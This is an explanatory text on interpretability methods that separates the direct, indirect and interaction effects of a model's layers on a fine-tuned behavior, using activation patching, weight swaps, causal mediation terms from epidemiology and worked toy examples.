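# Separating direct and mediated contributions of each layer to a fine-tuned behavioral change

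## State the question: which layers produced the change?

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to turn a general language model into one that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or keeps to a fixed format. The training adjusts numbers called weights, usually in every layer at once. To attribute the resulting change in behavior to particular layers, researchers run the model with some parts from before fine-tuning and others from after it, and record how the behavior changes.

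A company has tuned a model to answer in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. When asked for the capital of France, the base model (the checkpoint, or saved weights, from before fine-tuning) begins its answer with "The", while the tuned model begins with an opening brace. Several different changes to the layers would produce that brace. The early layers may now mark every question as a request for JSON, causing later layers that could already write JSON on request to produce it. The last few layers may instead raise the brace's score regardless of their input. Or the early and last layers may both have changed, with neither change having much effect without the other.

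We cannot distinguish a layer's direct contribution from its mediated one by looking at the output alone. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) trained pairs of models on identical responses in four formats, including JSON. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary English, and the other received it as an invented code such as ::DAX::. Both complied at least 99.8% of the time on new prompts. Yet in all six pairs, the code-trained model's late layers depended more on its altered early layers than the English-trained model's late layers did on theirs.

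### A layer adds to a running sum

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through several dozen layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors that arrive and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In symbols:

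h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream that arrives at layer l, across all token positions, and f_l is that layer's computation. Attention first brings each position information from earlier positions, not later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*), and a small network called an MLP then works on each position separately. The model generates its answer from the final state at the last position. A readout turns that state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities.

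Applying the equation from the first of L layers to the last gives

h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_{L−1}(h(L−1))

In a list with one entry per layer, every entry depends on the entries before it, so we can't simply read off each layer's contribution.

The tuned model and the base model have the same architecture and receive the same prompt. Only their weights differ, so each layer has a base version f_l^B and a tuned version f_l^T. The outcome Y is a number that represents the behavior, such as the logit of the brace minus the logit of "The". The total effect is the tuned model's Y minus the base model's Y on that prompt. If Y is −5 for the base model and +4 for the tuned model, the total effect to explain is 9 logits.

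### Why a layer-by-layer comparison misassigns credit

The obvious procedure is to record each layer's output in both models and look for the largest difference. What one records at layer l is

f_l^T(h^T(l)) − f_l^B(h^B(l))

and in this expression both the function and its input have changed. Suppose training left the layer's weights alone. The two functions are then identical, but the difference is still not zero in general, because the inputs differ.

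A toy model shows the size of the error. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. In the base model, layer 1 adds 1 and layer 2 adds three times its input, so the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 8. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 2, so the stream goes from 1 to 3 to 12. The final value rises by 4. Layer 1's output differs by 1 between the two models, and layer 2's differs by 3. Comparing the outputs therefore attributes three quarters of the change to layer 2, even though fine-tuning did not alter it.

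Something similar happens in real models. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only a small, selected set of entries in a LoRA adapter, a set of compact matrices added to a model's frozen weights. Between 70% and 98% of the selected entries were in layers 0 to 4. The researchers then translated each layer's state into predicted tokens and compared the top 25 with those of the base model. Agreement was lowest in the later layers. A minority of the trained entries were in higher layers, so the later layers did more than pass on earlier changes, but looking only where the change was most visible would have missed most of the weights that produced it.

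Measuring how much each layer's weights changed does not reliably show which layers produced the behavioral change either. In a 64-layer code model, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the squared weight change was only mildly above average in layers 24 to 36, yet exchanging layers 24 to 31 between two versions of the model accounted for about half of the difference in how often their programs timed out. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.79) in one 13-billion-parameter model between how far a layer's weights moved and how similar its states stayed to the base model's. This correlation could arise because new weights alter their own layer's output, or because differences accumulate with depth, since the weight changes in that model also grew with depth. The study then exchanged blocks of layers between the base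 and fine-tuned models, which is the kind of test that can separate these explanations. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a similarity measure can locate a divergence between two checkpoints without establishing that the divergence matters to the behavior.

### Two meanings of "mediated"

In causal analysis, an intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value instead of letting the system produce it, and a counterfactual is the value the outcome would take under that intervention. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) writes Y_x(u) for the value of Y in situation u when an intervention sets X to x. With a language model, the situation is a prompt, and one can compute the counterfactual by running the prompt again with the intervention applied.

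A mediator is an intermediate variable between a cause and its effect. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. Part of the drug's total effect then runs through the aspirin. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to neural networks, where any component can be a mediator. They define a component's indirect effect as the difference in the output from setting that component to another value.

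The word "mediated" is ambiguous for a layer in the middle of a fine-tuned model, because the layer can be a mediator, a cause, or both. As a mediator, it receives a residual stream that earlier layers have altered and passes the change on. The change in its output that comes only from this altered input is its inherited effect. As a cause, it adds something to the residual stream through its own new weights, and later layers are the mediators. The part of this addition that reaches the outcome only because later layers respond to it is the layer's downstream-mediated effect. The part that travels through the residual stream to the readout with no later layer responding takes the direct route.

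In the toy model, layer 1's change adds 1 to the output directly and another 3 through layer 2. Those 3 units count as both layer 1's downstream-mediated effect and layer 2's inherited effect, so adding up both layers' effects gives a total of 7, although the output changed by only 4.

Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and found that post-training made their answers less sensitive to the difference on average. For two models with checkpoints from each training stage, he joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another (model stitching) and traced the loss of sensitivity to weights in the early layers. Copying internal states between checkpoints also transferred the loss when the states came from mid-depth onward, at the positions after the text. The weights that made the change are therefore in the early layers, but one can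 intercept it in the middle and later states.

### Activation patching and weight swaps

Those two findings came from different interventions. Activation patching replaces an activation (any intermediate value in the network) in one run with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the common form, in which the two runs use different prompts. For example, one saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", runs "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. With a base and tuned pair, the prompt stays the same and the saved value comes from the other model. That value depends on every layer up to the point where it was saved, so a successful patch at layer 20 shows that the activation there carries the change, but not whether layer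 20 or an earlier layer produced it.

A weight swap replaces one layer's weights in one model with the same layer's weights from the other, then runs the remaining layers as usual. If the tuned weights go into the base model, they receive the base model's input, so upstream changes cannot contribute to the effect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied the idea to single attention heads and MLP neurons and compared it with activation patching. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in shallow layers, with little overlap. Sun and colleagues conclude that the shallow neurons are candidate sources and that the middle heads gather and route their output. Their score measured how well a patch restored an internal direction associated with the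 instruction, not the answer itself, so "source" here means the source of that direction.

Both interventions create a hybrid run, a forward pass that uses some weights or activations from the base model and the rest from the tuned model. Path patching refines this by letting a changed activation reach only chosen later components, which separates the direct route from the others.

### Choosing the number that stands for the behavior

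All these experiments need an outcome measure, and the choice affects which layers get credit. Heimersheim and Nanda favor the logit difference between two tokens. Layers add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a layer that adds one to the difference gets a score of about one whatever the other layers do. However, the difference can rise because the wrong token's logit falls, not only because the right token's logit rises. If a model strongly prefers "The", a patch that only damages the model will look like progress toward JSON, so one should check the two logits separately.

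Measuring a logit difference also requires choosing which tokens to compare. Zhou lets both models generate from the same prompt until their top choices first differ, and takes the two competing tokens at that position. If the behavior is a longer answer, one can sum the log-probabilities of all its tokens and subtract the same sum for a rival answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) scored arithmetic both ways and found smaller effects on the complete answer than on the single digit of interest, which is a reason not to base a claim about answers on one token. Most people care less about these scores than about a rate, such as the share of answers that a program or a human judge accepts as valid JSON. Ciaperoni and colleagues imagine a medical model that sends urgent cases to a doctor in 90% of prompts before an update and 20% after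 it.

Rates and probabilities are flawed measures for attribution because they are bounded, and a bounded scale can create an interaction (an effect that appears only when two changes are present together) where the model has none. Suppose two layers each independently add 2 logits to the margin of the brace over "The", and the model can output only those two tokens.

| Logit difference before tuning | P(brace), neither change | One change | Both changes | Surplus over adding the two effects |
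|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | +28 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 points |

The same two independent changes look cooperative on one prompt, additive on the next and redundant on the third. A threshold measure is more misleading, because if the starting value is −3 and we count only whether the brace wins, neither change scores anything alone but together they get the full score.

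Statisticians have long known that whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In their lung cancer example, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added and 221 if they multiplied, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative one. In a simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), taking the logarithm of the outcome removes a significant interaction. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for the risk, its logarithm and the log-odds. In a choice between two tokens,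 the log-odds equal the logit difference. No such rescaling can remove the interaction if a layer's new weights make the brace more likely given the base model's input but less likely given the tuned model's.

The choice of metric can also hide a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for two attention heads in the small model GPT-2 that push against the correct answer. On the same prompts, measuring logit difference revealed both heads, while measuring probability revealed only one. It therefore seems best to divide the effect on the logit difference and report the rate beside it. Zhou does this for five released model pairs and finds that the interaction between early and late layers averages 1.68 logits, or 30.9 percentage points when measured by how often the tuned model's token ranks first. Because logit difference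 is unbounded, the 1.68-logit interaction cannot be an artifact of a bounded scale.

### What depends on the answer

Engineers who want to edit a behavior need to know which weights to change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) took five adjacent layers from a model trained to be less sycophantic (less prone to tell users what they want to hear) and put them into a sibling without that training. The hybrid showed about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept its other capabilities. An edit this small works only because those layers produce most of their effect when acting on the sibling's residual stream.

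The same condition applies to merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes grafting spans of layers from a reasoning-trained model into instruction-tuned ones without further training. A graft omits the donor's earlier layers, so it loses any part of the skill that depended on them. Sun and colleagues used their weight-patching scores to decide how much each expert model should contribute to each component, and obtained the best overall average among the merging methods they compared.

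Auditors need an answer partly for legal reasons. Ciaperoni and colleagues cite rules such as the EU AI Act, which requires a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system to show what changed and to document the causal chain behind a serious incident. A finding that "the change is in the last eight layers" does not meet that standard if those layers only pass on what earlier layers supply. In such cases, Zhou calls for also measuring the effect of the late layers when the base model supplies their input.

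Starting from that measurement, an analyst picks one boundary between two layers, runs every pairing of upstream state and late stack, and asks which causal assumptions justify calling the results "direct" and "indirect". The next step is to take a single layer, separate the effect of its own weights from that of its changed input, and then follow its change to the output. Dividing the effect among all the layers requires a rule for sharing out interactions and, in large models, gradient estimates in place of exact runs. Nobody trained the hybrids that produce these numbers, so the hybrids need testing before one reads much into the published measurements or compares them with what happens when developers train only some of the layers.

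## Run the four combinations at one boundary

Cut a 32-layer model at one boundary, say after its first 19 layers. Everything the early layers did is now in the residual stream that arrives there, the upstream state U. The remaining layers are the late stack L. Two models give two upstream states, U_B from the base model and U_D from the tuned model, and two late stacks, L_B and L_D. (The D comes from Zhou, whose word for a tuned model is "descendant".) Either state can go into either stack, which makes four runs:

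| | Base late stack | Tuned late stack |
|---|---|---|
| Base upstream state | Y(U_B, L_B), the base model | Y(U_B, L_D), a hybrid |
| Tuned upstream state | Y(U_D, L_B), a hybrid | Y(U_D, L_D), the tuned model |

The total effect is the bottom right cell minus the top left one.

To make a hybrid, Zhou runs the complete token sequence through one model up to the boundary, writes the resulting state into the other model at every token position, and runs that model's late layers from there. The patch has to cover every position because attention in the late layers copies information between positions, so patching only the last one would let those layers read the wrong model's state from the others. Zhou also discards the attention cache, which stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, because a cache from the wrong model would contaminate the hybrid in the same way. To check the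 code, one can write a model's own state back into itself, which should reproduce its logits exactly.

Fine-tuning may also have changed the final readout. Zhou's main analysis of released models uses the tuned model's readout in all four runs, so that only the state and the stack vary. As a result, Y(U_B, L_B) is not exactly the base model's own outcome, and the total leaves out the effect of applying the new readout to the base model's final state. If the readout is instead treated as part of the late stack, the first and last runs are the two real models, but a change in the readout shows up as a late-stack effect.

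Each model computes its upstream state once, and each late stack runs twice, once on each upstream state. If the boundary is past the middle, the two hybrids together add less compute than one extra pass through the whole model.

### Natural, pure and total effects

Epidemiologists already had names for the differences between such runs, because a drug can also act both directly and through something else it changes. In Pearl's example, a drug changes how much aspirin patients take, so we can isolate the drug's direct effect only by holding aspirin use fixed, and there are two ways to do that.

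One is to choose a dose z, give it to everybody, and compare recovery with and without the drug. Pearl calls this difference, Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), the controlled direct effect, where x stands for treatment and x* for no treatment. The other is to let each patient take whatever aspirin he or she would have taken without the drug. Write Z(x*) for that amount and Z(x) for the amount the same patient would take under treatment. Pearl then defines:

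natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

For the natural indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Both definitions disable a causal path rather than set the aspirin dose to a number the analyst picked. A manufacturer would disable the path through aspirin by finding a version of the drug that causes no headaches. A hybrid run disables a path in a language model by changing the late stack while keeping its input as it was before the change.

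The two natural effects need not add up to the total. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the whole effect is an interaction.

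Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of going from x* to x equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the forward direct and indirect effects. In other systems, the size of the direct effect can depend on whether the change starts from x* or x.

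Robins and Greenland had already named both ends in 1992. An effect is pure if everything else stays at its untreated value, and total if everything else already has its treated value. Now let tuning be the treatment and the upstream state the mediator. The four effects become four differences between runs:

| Effect | In the drug example | In the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) |
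| Total direct | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x)) | Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) |
| Pure indirect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B) |
| Total indirect | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) | Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_D) |

Authors disagree about which of these to call the "natural indirect effect", so "pure" and "total" are safer terms. Pearl uses the name for the pure effect. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, use it for the total one, as do Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, who explain the clash in a footnote. Adding Pearl's direct effect to Gao's indirect effect gives the total effect, but adding it to Pearl's own indirect effect generally does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by labeling each effect with a string of zeros and ones that records whether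 the other inputs had their untreated or treated values. It also warns that the all-zero effects need not sum to the total effect, so dividing one of them by their sum does not give its share of the total effect.

### Three terms from four runs

The residual stream is the only connection between the layers before and after a given boundary, so fine-tuning can change the outcome in only two ways. The tuned early layers may pass on a different state, which is the indirect effect, or the late layers' new weights may process the state they receive differently, which is the direct effect.

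An early layer's output counts here as an indirect effect even when it takes the direct route to the readout, because it crosses the boundary as part of U.

To derive the split, start from the total effect, then add and subtract the hybrid Y(U_D, L_B):

Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)] + [Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

The second bracket is the pure indirect effect. The first is the total direct effect, or what replacing the late stack does when the upstream state is already the tuned one. Zhou calls it Δ_D, and uses Δ_B for the same replacement after the base state, which is the pure direct effect:

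Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Writing Δ_D as Δ_B plus whatever is left over gives

total effect = pure direct + pure indirect + (Δ_D − Δ_B)

and the leftover, written out, is

Δ_D − Δ_B = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B)

This is the three-way split of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who calls the last term the mediated interaction. Gao and colleagues write a for the treatment, a* for its reference level, and M(a) and M(a*) for the mediator's values under each. Their formula for the interaction takes the outcome when treatment and mediator both have their treated values, subtracts the two outcomes in which only one of them does, and adds the outcome in which neither does. If a is the tuned weights, a* the base weights, M(a) U_D and M(a*) U_B, the formula matches the expression above term by term. Zhou's average interaction of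 1.68 logits (2.44 after the tuned state minus 0.76 after the base state) is therefore an average mediated interaction in VanderWeele's sense.

Zhou calls this quantity the upstream-dependence interaction, which describes only one of its meanings. The same four terms can be regrouped as the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, which is how much more the altered state adds when the tuned late stack receives it than when the untuned one does. The interaction therefore measures both how far the late change depends on the early one and the reverse, so the four runs cannot show which change depends on the other.

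### A two-layer network

A network small enough to work by hand shows all the terms at once. The input is 0. Layer 1 adds a constant a, which is 0 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model. Layer 2 receives the running sum h and adds k·max(h − 1, 0), so it adds nothing until h passes 1, and from there k for every unit above 1. Fine-tuning raises k from 1 to 2. The outcome is the final sum:

Y = a + k·max(a − 1, 0)

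Put the boundary between the layers, so that layer 2 is the late stack.

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| base | tuned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tuned | base | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| tuned | tuned | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The total effect is 7. The pure direct effect is 0 − 0 = 0, the pure indirect effect is 5 − 0 = 5, and the interaction is 7 − 5 − 0 + 0 = 2. Of the indirect effect, layer 1 supplies 3 itself, and the old layer 2 supplies 2 in response to its new input. The interaction is the product of a rise of 1 in k and a rise of 2 in the amount by which the stream exceeds the threshold. Pearl's relation also holds. The indirect effect is 5, the direct effect of going back from tuned to base is 5 − 7 = −2, and 5 − (−2) = 7, which is the total effect.

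Layer 2's contribution can correctly be measured as 0 or 2, depending on which model is used for the test. Copying the new layer 2 into the base model changes nothing, so its pure direct effect, the effect of the new weights in the base model, is 0. Putting the old layer 2 back into the tuned model lowers the outcome from 7 to 5, so its total direct effect, the amount the tuned model loses without the new weights, is 2. Someone who wants to transplant a skill needs the pure direct effect, while someone who wants to repair a tuned model by restoring one layer needs the total direct effect.

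Layer 1's contribution also has two values, 5 when we add it to the base model and 7 when we remove it from the tuned one. The contributions measured from the base model sum to 0 + 5 = 5, which is less than the total change of 7, and those measured from the tuned model sum to 2 + 7 = 9, which is more. The sum is 7 if we measure one layer from the base model and the other from the tuned model, which is equivalent to installing the layers one at a time. If we install layer 1 first, it contributes 5 and layer 2 then contributes 2. If we install layer 2 first, it contributes 0 and layer 1 then contributes 7. In both orders, the whole interaction is counted in the contribution of the layer installed second.

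The classical decomposition, as Gao and colleagues call it, follows the second of these orders, so the indirect effect includes the interaction. This can be justified in medicine because the mediated interaction exists only if the treatment changes the mediator. In a fine-tune, the same reasoning equally supports including the interaction in the direct effect, because the interaction also disappears if tuning doesn't change the late weights. The same training run changed the weights in both halves, so it seems better to report the interaction separately than to assign it to one half by convention.

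The threshold in layer 2 explains why the pure direct effect is exactly zero, but an interaction doesn't require a threshold. In the earlier toy model, layer 2 adds three times its input, and that input rises from 2 to 3 because layer 1 changed. The four runs, in the same order as in the table, give 8, 8, 12 and 12, and the split correctly assigns all 4 units to the upstream state. If fine-tuning also raises the multiplier from three to four, the runs give 8, 10, 12 and 15, so the pure direct effect is 2, the pure indirect effect is 4 and the interaction is 1. Both versions of layer 2 are linear, and the interaction arises because a larger multiplier acts on a larger input.

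Between a base model and its fine-tuned copy, the interaction can be nonzero even if the late stack is affine (linear plus a constant), because fine-tuning changes the late stack too. This differs from the single-model result of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who apply the same three-way split to one set of weights and two prompts, with an attention head or similar component as the mediator. In their setting, the interaction vanishes if the rest of the network is affine. They also show that the two usual directions of activation patching measure different indirect effects, one pure and one total.

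### The fourth term, and why it vanishes

VanderWeele also has a four-way split, which divides the pure direct effect in two. One first picks a reference value m* for the mediator. The controlled direct effect is then the effect of the treatment with the mediator fixed at m*. What remains of the pure direct effect is the reference interaction, which Gao and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

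[Y(a, M(a*)) − Y(a*, M(a*))] − [Y(a, m*) − Y(a*, m*)]

The reference interaction measures how much the effect of the treatment changes as the mediator moves from a reference value m* to the value it would have had without the treatment. In the drug example, the obvious m* is no aspirin. Some patients take aspirin for their back whether or not they get the drug. If aspirin strengthens the drug, part of the drug's pure direct effect on these patients comes from its interaction with aspirin they would have taken anyway, and the reference interaction is that part. The mediated interaction involves only the aspirin that patients take because of the drug.

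If M(a*) equals m*, the two brackets are identical and the reference interaction is zero, as Gao and colleagues note for a single individual. In a population, no single m* can match everyone's untreated value. But with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, a base language model's state at the boundary is always the same vector, U_B, apart from small rounding differences between machines. We can therefore record U_B for each prompt and use it as m*. The reference interaction is then zero, the controlled direct effect equals the pure direct effect, and the four-way split reduces to the three-way one.

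Determinism alone would not achieve this. If we set m* to 2 in the two-layer network instead of the base value of 0, the old layer 2 gives a final sum of 3 and the new one gives 4, so the controlled direct effect is 1. The reference interaction is then 0 − 1 = −1. The four terms become 1, −1, 2 and 5, which still add up to 7, but the first two are computed at a state that neither model reaches. The same would happen in a real model if the reference were the zero vector or the average state over many prompts. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect stay at 2 and 5 whatever m* is.

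### Reading the sign of the interaction

Go back to the company whose tuned model answers in JSON, with a margin for the opening brace that rises from −5 to +4 logits. Here are four imaginary fine-tunes with exactly those endpoints:

| Fine-tune | Y(U_B, L_B) | Y(U_B, L_D) | Y(U_D, L_B) | Y(U_D, L_D) | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers do it all | −5 | −5 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
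| Late layers do it all | −5 | +4 | −5 | +4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | −5 | −5 | −5 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Either is enough | −5 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 9 | 9 | −9 |

The company would see the same brace on this prompt from all four, but editing the model affects them differently. If both halves are necessary, restoring either one to its base version removes the entire behavior. If either half is enough, restoring one changes nothing, and an engineer who tested only that would wrongly conclude that the restored half had no part in the behavior.

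The first and third rows both depend on an altered upstream state, but only the third also needs the tuned late stack. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate a similar difference with irreversible and reversible damage. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and infertility can follow even after the exposure has ended. This is pure mediation, and the first row resembles it because the base late stack is enough to produce the brace once the state has changed. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. This is mediated interaction, and it resembles the third row, where the altered state has an effect only when the late stack is also tuned.

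A positive interaction means that the effect of the late stack's new weights on the outcome is higher after the tuned state than after the base state, but both effects can still be negative. If the replacement lowers the brace's margin by 3 logits after the base state and by 1 after the tuned state, the interaction is +2. A negative interaction may mean that the benefit shrinks (from +2 to +1, say) or that it turns into harm (from +1 to −1). One should therefore report Δ_B along with the interaction, so that readers can calculate Δ_D and see which case applies.

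The sign of an interaction does not identify the mechanism behind it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the terms for attention heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names. One head that copies the correct name had a pure indirect effect of 2.58 logits and an interaction of −2.28, so its effect in the intact model was only 0.29. Earlier heads that detect repeated words had pure effects near zero and positive interactions, because their output helps only when other heads can use it. Two heads that push toward the wrong name also had positive interactions, in their case because the rest of the model partly offset the harm. These figures compare two prompts, not two sets of weights, but the same caution applies to both.

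A negative interaction suggests that a component duplicates something, but it doesn't identify what. In GPT-2, disabling the main name-copying heads made almost no difference (0.02 logits at most) to the effect of three of the four "backup" heads with clearly similar behavior. Those three look like spares for the main heads, but what they overlapped with was elsewhere in the network. At a layer boundary the interaction is even less specific, because it covers everything that changed above the cut and everything that changed below it.

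An interaction of zero is easiest to understand if we write g(U) for what replacing the late stack does to the outcome when the upstream state is U:

g(U) = Y(U, L_D) − Y(U, L_B)

The interaction is g(U_D) − g(U_B), and it is zero exactly when the replacement has the same effect at both states. This happens if fine-tuning did not change one of the halves, or if the new late weights add a constant that does not depend on the state. It can also happen if the two states are too close together for the effects to differ. If the tuned layer 1 in the two-layer network added 0.8 instead of 3, the stream would never reach the threshold and the interaction would be zero, even though k had doubled. A prompt with a larger input could still give a nonzero interaction.

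The interaction is also often zero in artificial models whose parts do not share information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from programs. Tracr gives each program variable its own portion of the residual stream, and in 99 of the 129 models the interaction was negligible for every component and input. Ordinary training does not enforce this separation, so one should measure the interaction in a real fine-tune before assuming it is zero.

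Each of the three terms is a sum and difference of outcomes, so their averages over many prompts still add up to the average total effect. The terms are more informative in logits than as percentages of the total effect. Where either half alone is enough to produce the full effect, the pure direct effect and the pure indirect effect are each 100% of the total and the interaction is −100%, and on a prompt with a total effect near zero the percentages can be enormous. It also helps to report the spread across prompts, because an average interaction of zero may come from +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half.

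## Check which causal assumptions the split needs

In a study of people, two of the four runs are missing. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so a doctor can observe the outcome with everything treated or with everything untreated. She cannot observe what the drug would do to a patient who took only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. Statisticians need assumptions to infer the average outcomes of the missing runs from other patients. They call an effect identified if those assumptions and unlimited data would leave it only one possible value.

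Researchers can fill all four cells by rerunning a language model on the same prompt, so most of the assumptions hold automatically or become unnecessary. One assumption becomes a question of how to interpret the hybrid runs, and researchers also have a new choice to make when the mediator is a single layer.

### What a study of people must assume

In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) analyze an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a newscast about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters suspected that the second version made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. The newscast version is the treatment T, concern for order is the mediator M, and tolerance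 is the outcome Y. X is what the researchers know about each student beforehand.

The effect through M is identified under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", the bar means "among students who share", and t and t′ can each be either newscast. Random assignment guarantees the first line, which rules out confounding, meaning a common cause, between the newscast and either the mediator or the outcome.

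The second line rules out common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Random assignment doesn't help here, because nobody assigned the students' attitudes. Conservative students, for example, may both care more about order and be more sympathetic to the Klan. The second line must also hold without adjusting for anything the newscast changed. If the public-order version frightened some students, and fear affected both their concern for order and their tolerance, measuring the fear would not in general remove the bias. Imai and colleagues stress that even a randomized experiment cannot test the assumption directly.

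The split also requires positivity and consistency. Positivity means that among students with the same X, each newscast has some chance of being shown, and each level of concern has some chance of following it. Consistency means that a given level of concern has the same effect on tolerance whatever produced it, so a student whose concern rose after a burglary must respond like one whose concern rose because of the newscast.

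Leaving out X for simplicity, these conditions give a formula for a missing cell:

E[Y(t, M(t′))] = Σ_m E[Y | T = t, M = m] · P(M = m | T = t′)

The formula takes the average tolerance at each level of concern among students who saw one newscast and weights it by how common that level was among students who saw the other.

The second line of sequential ignorability also contains a stranger assumption. Because t and t′ may differ, it can relate a student's tolerance after one newscast to the concern the same student would have felt after the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write this assumption as Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), where a and a′ are the two treatments, and show that it can fail even when the assumptions within each single world hold.

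Their example is knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. Imagine a gene that, without surgery, affects quality of life only by slowing people down. With surgery, it no longer affects walking speed but causes bad scars that lower quality of life. The gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, the two quantities the formula combines, even though it isn't an ordinary confounder in either world. In one simulated case with a yes-or-no outcome, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the same data were compatible with any value from −0.42 to 0.57.

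Robins and Greenland described an experiment that would check the assumption, in which researchers observe a person under treatment, return everything to how it was before, and observe the same person without treatment. This is rarely possible with patients, but researchers ordinarily compare two checkpoints this way.

### The same list for a network

A structural causal model consists of background variables, functions that determine every other variable from them, and a probability distribution over the background variables. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that a neural network already has this form. The input text is the background variable, the activations follow from it deterministically, and the computation graph is the causal graph. Replacing an activation is a full causal intervention. Running a model does not change its weights, so one run does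 not affect the next.

Running every prompt through both models removes confounding of the treatment, but only if both models receive the same tokens. If only the tuned model gets its usual chat template (the markers that developers put around a user's message), the total effect combines the effect of the template with the effect of the weight changes. The treatment also includes everything that changed the weights between the two checkpoints. If a developer trained the model in three stages, comparing the first checkpoint with the last cannot show which stage caused the effect.

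The prompt is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. For example, a request that mentions a configuration file may alter the upstream state and also raise the brace's score by other means. The prompt doesn't confound the comparison here, because it stays fixed across the four runs and the analyst sets the state directly. It would confound the analysis if someone skipped the hybrid runs and instead correlated a feature of the state with the brace's margin across many prompts.

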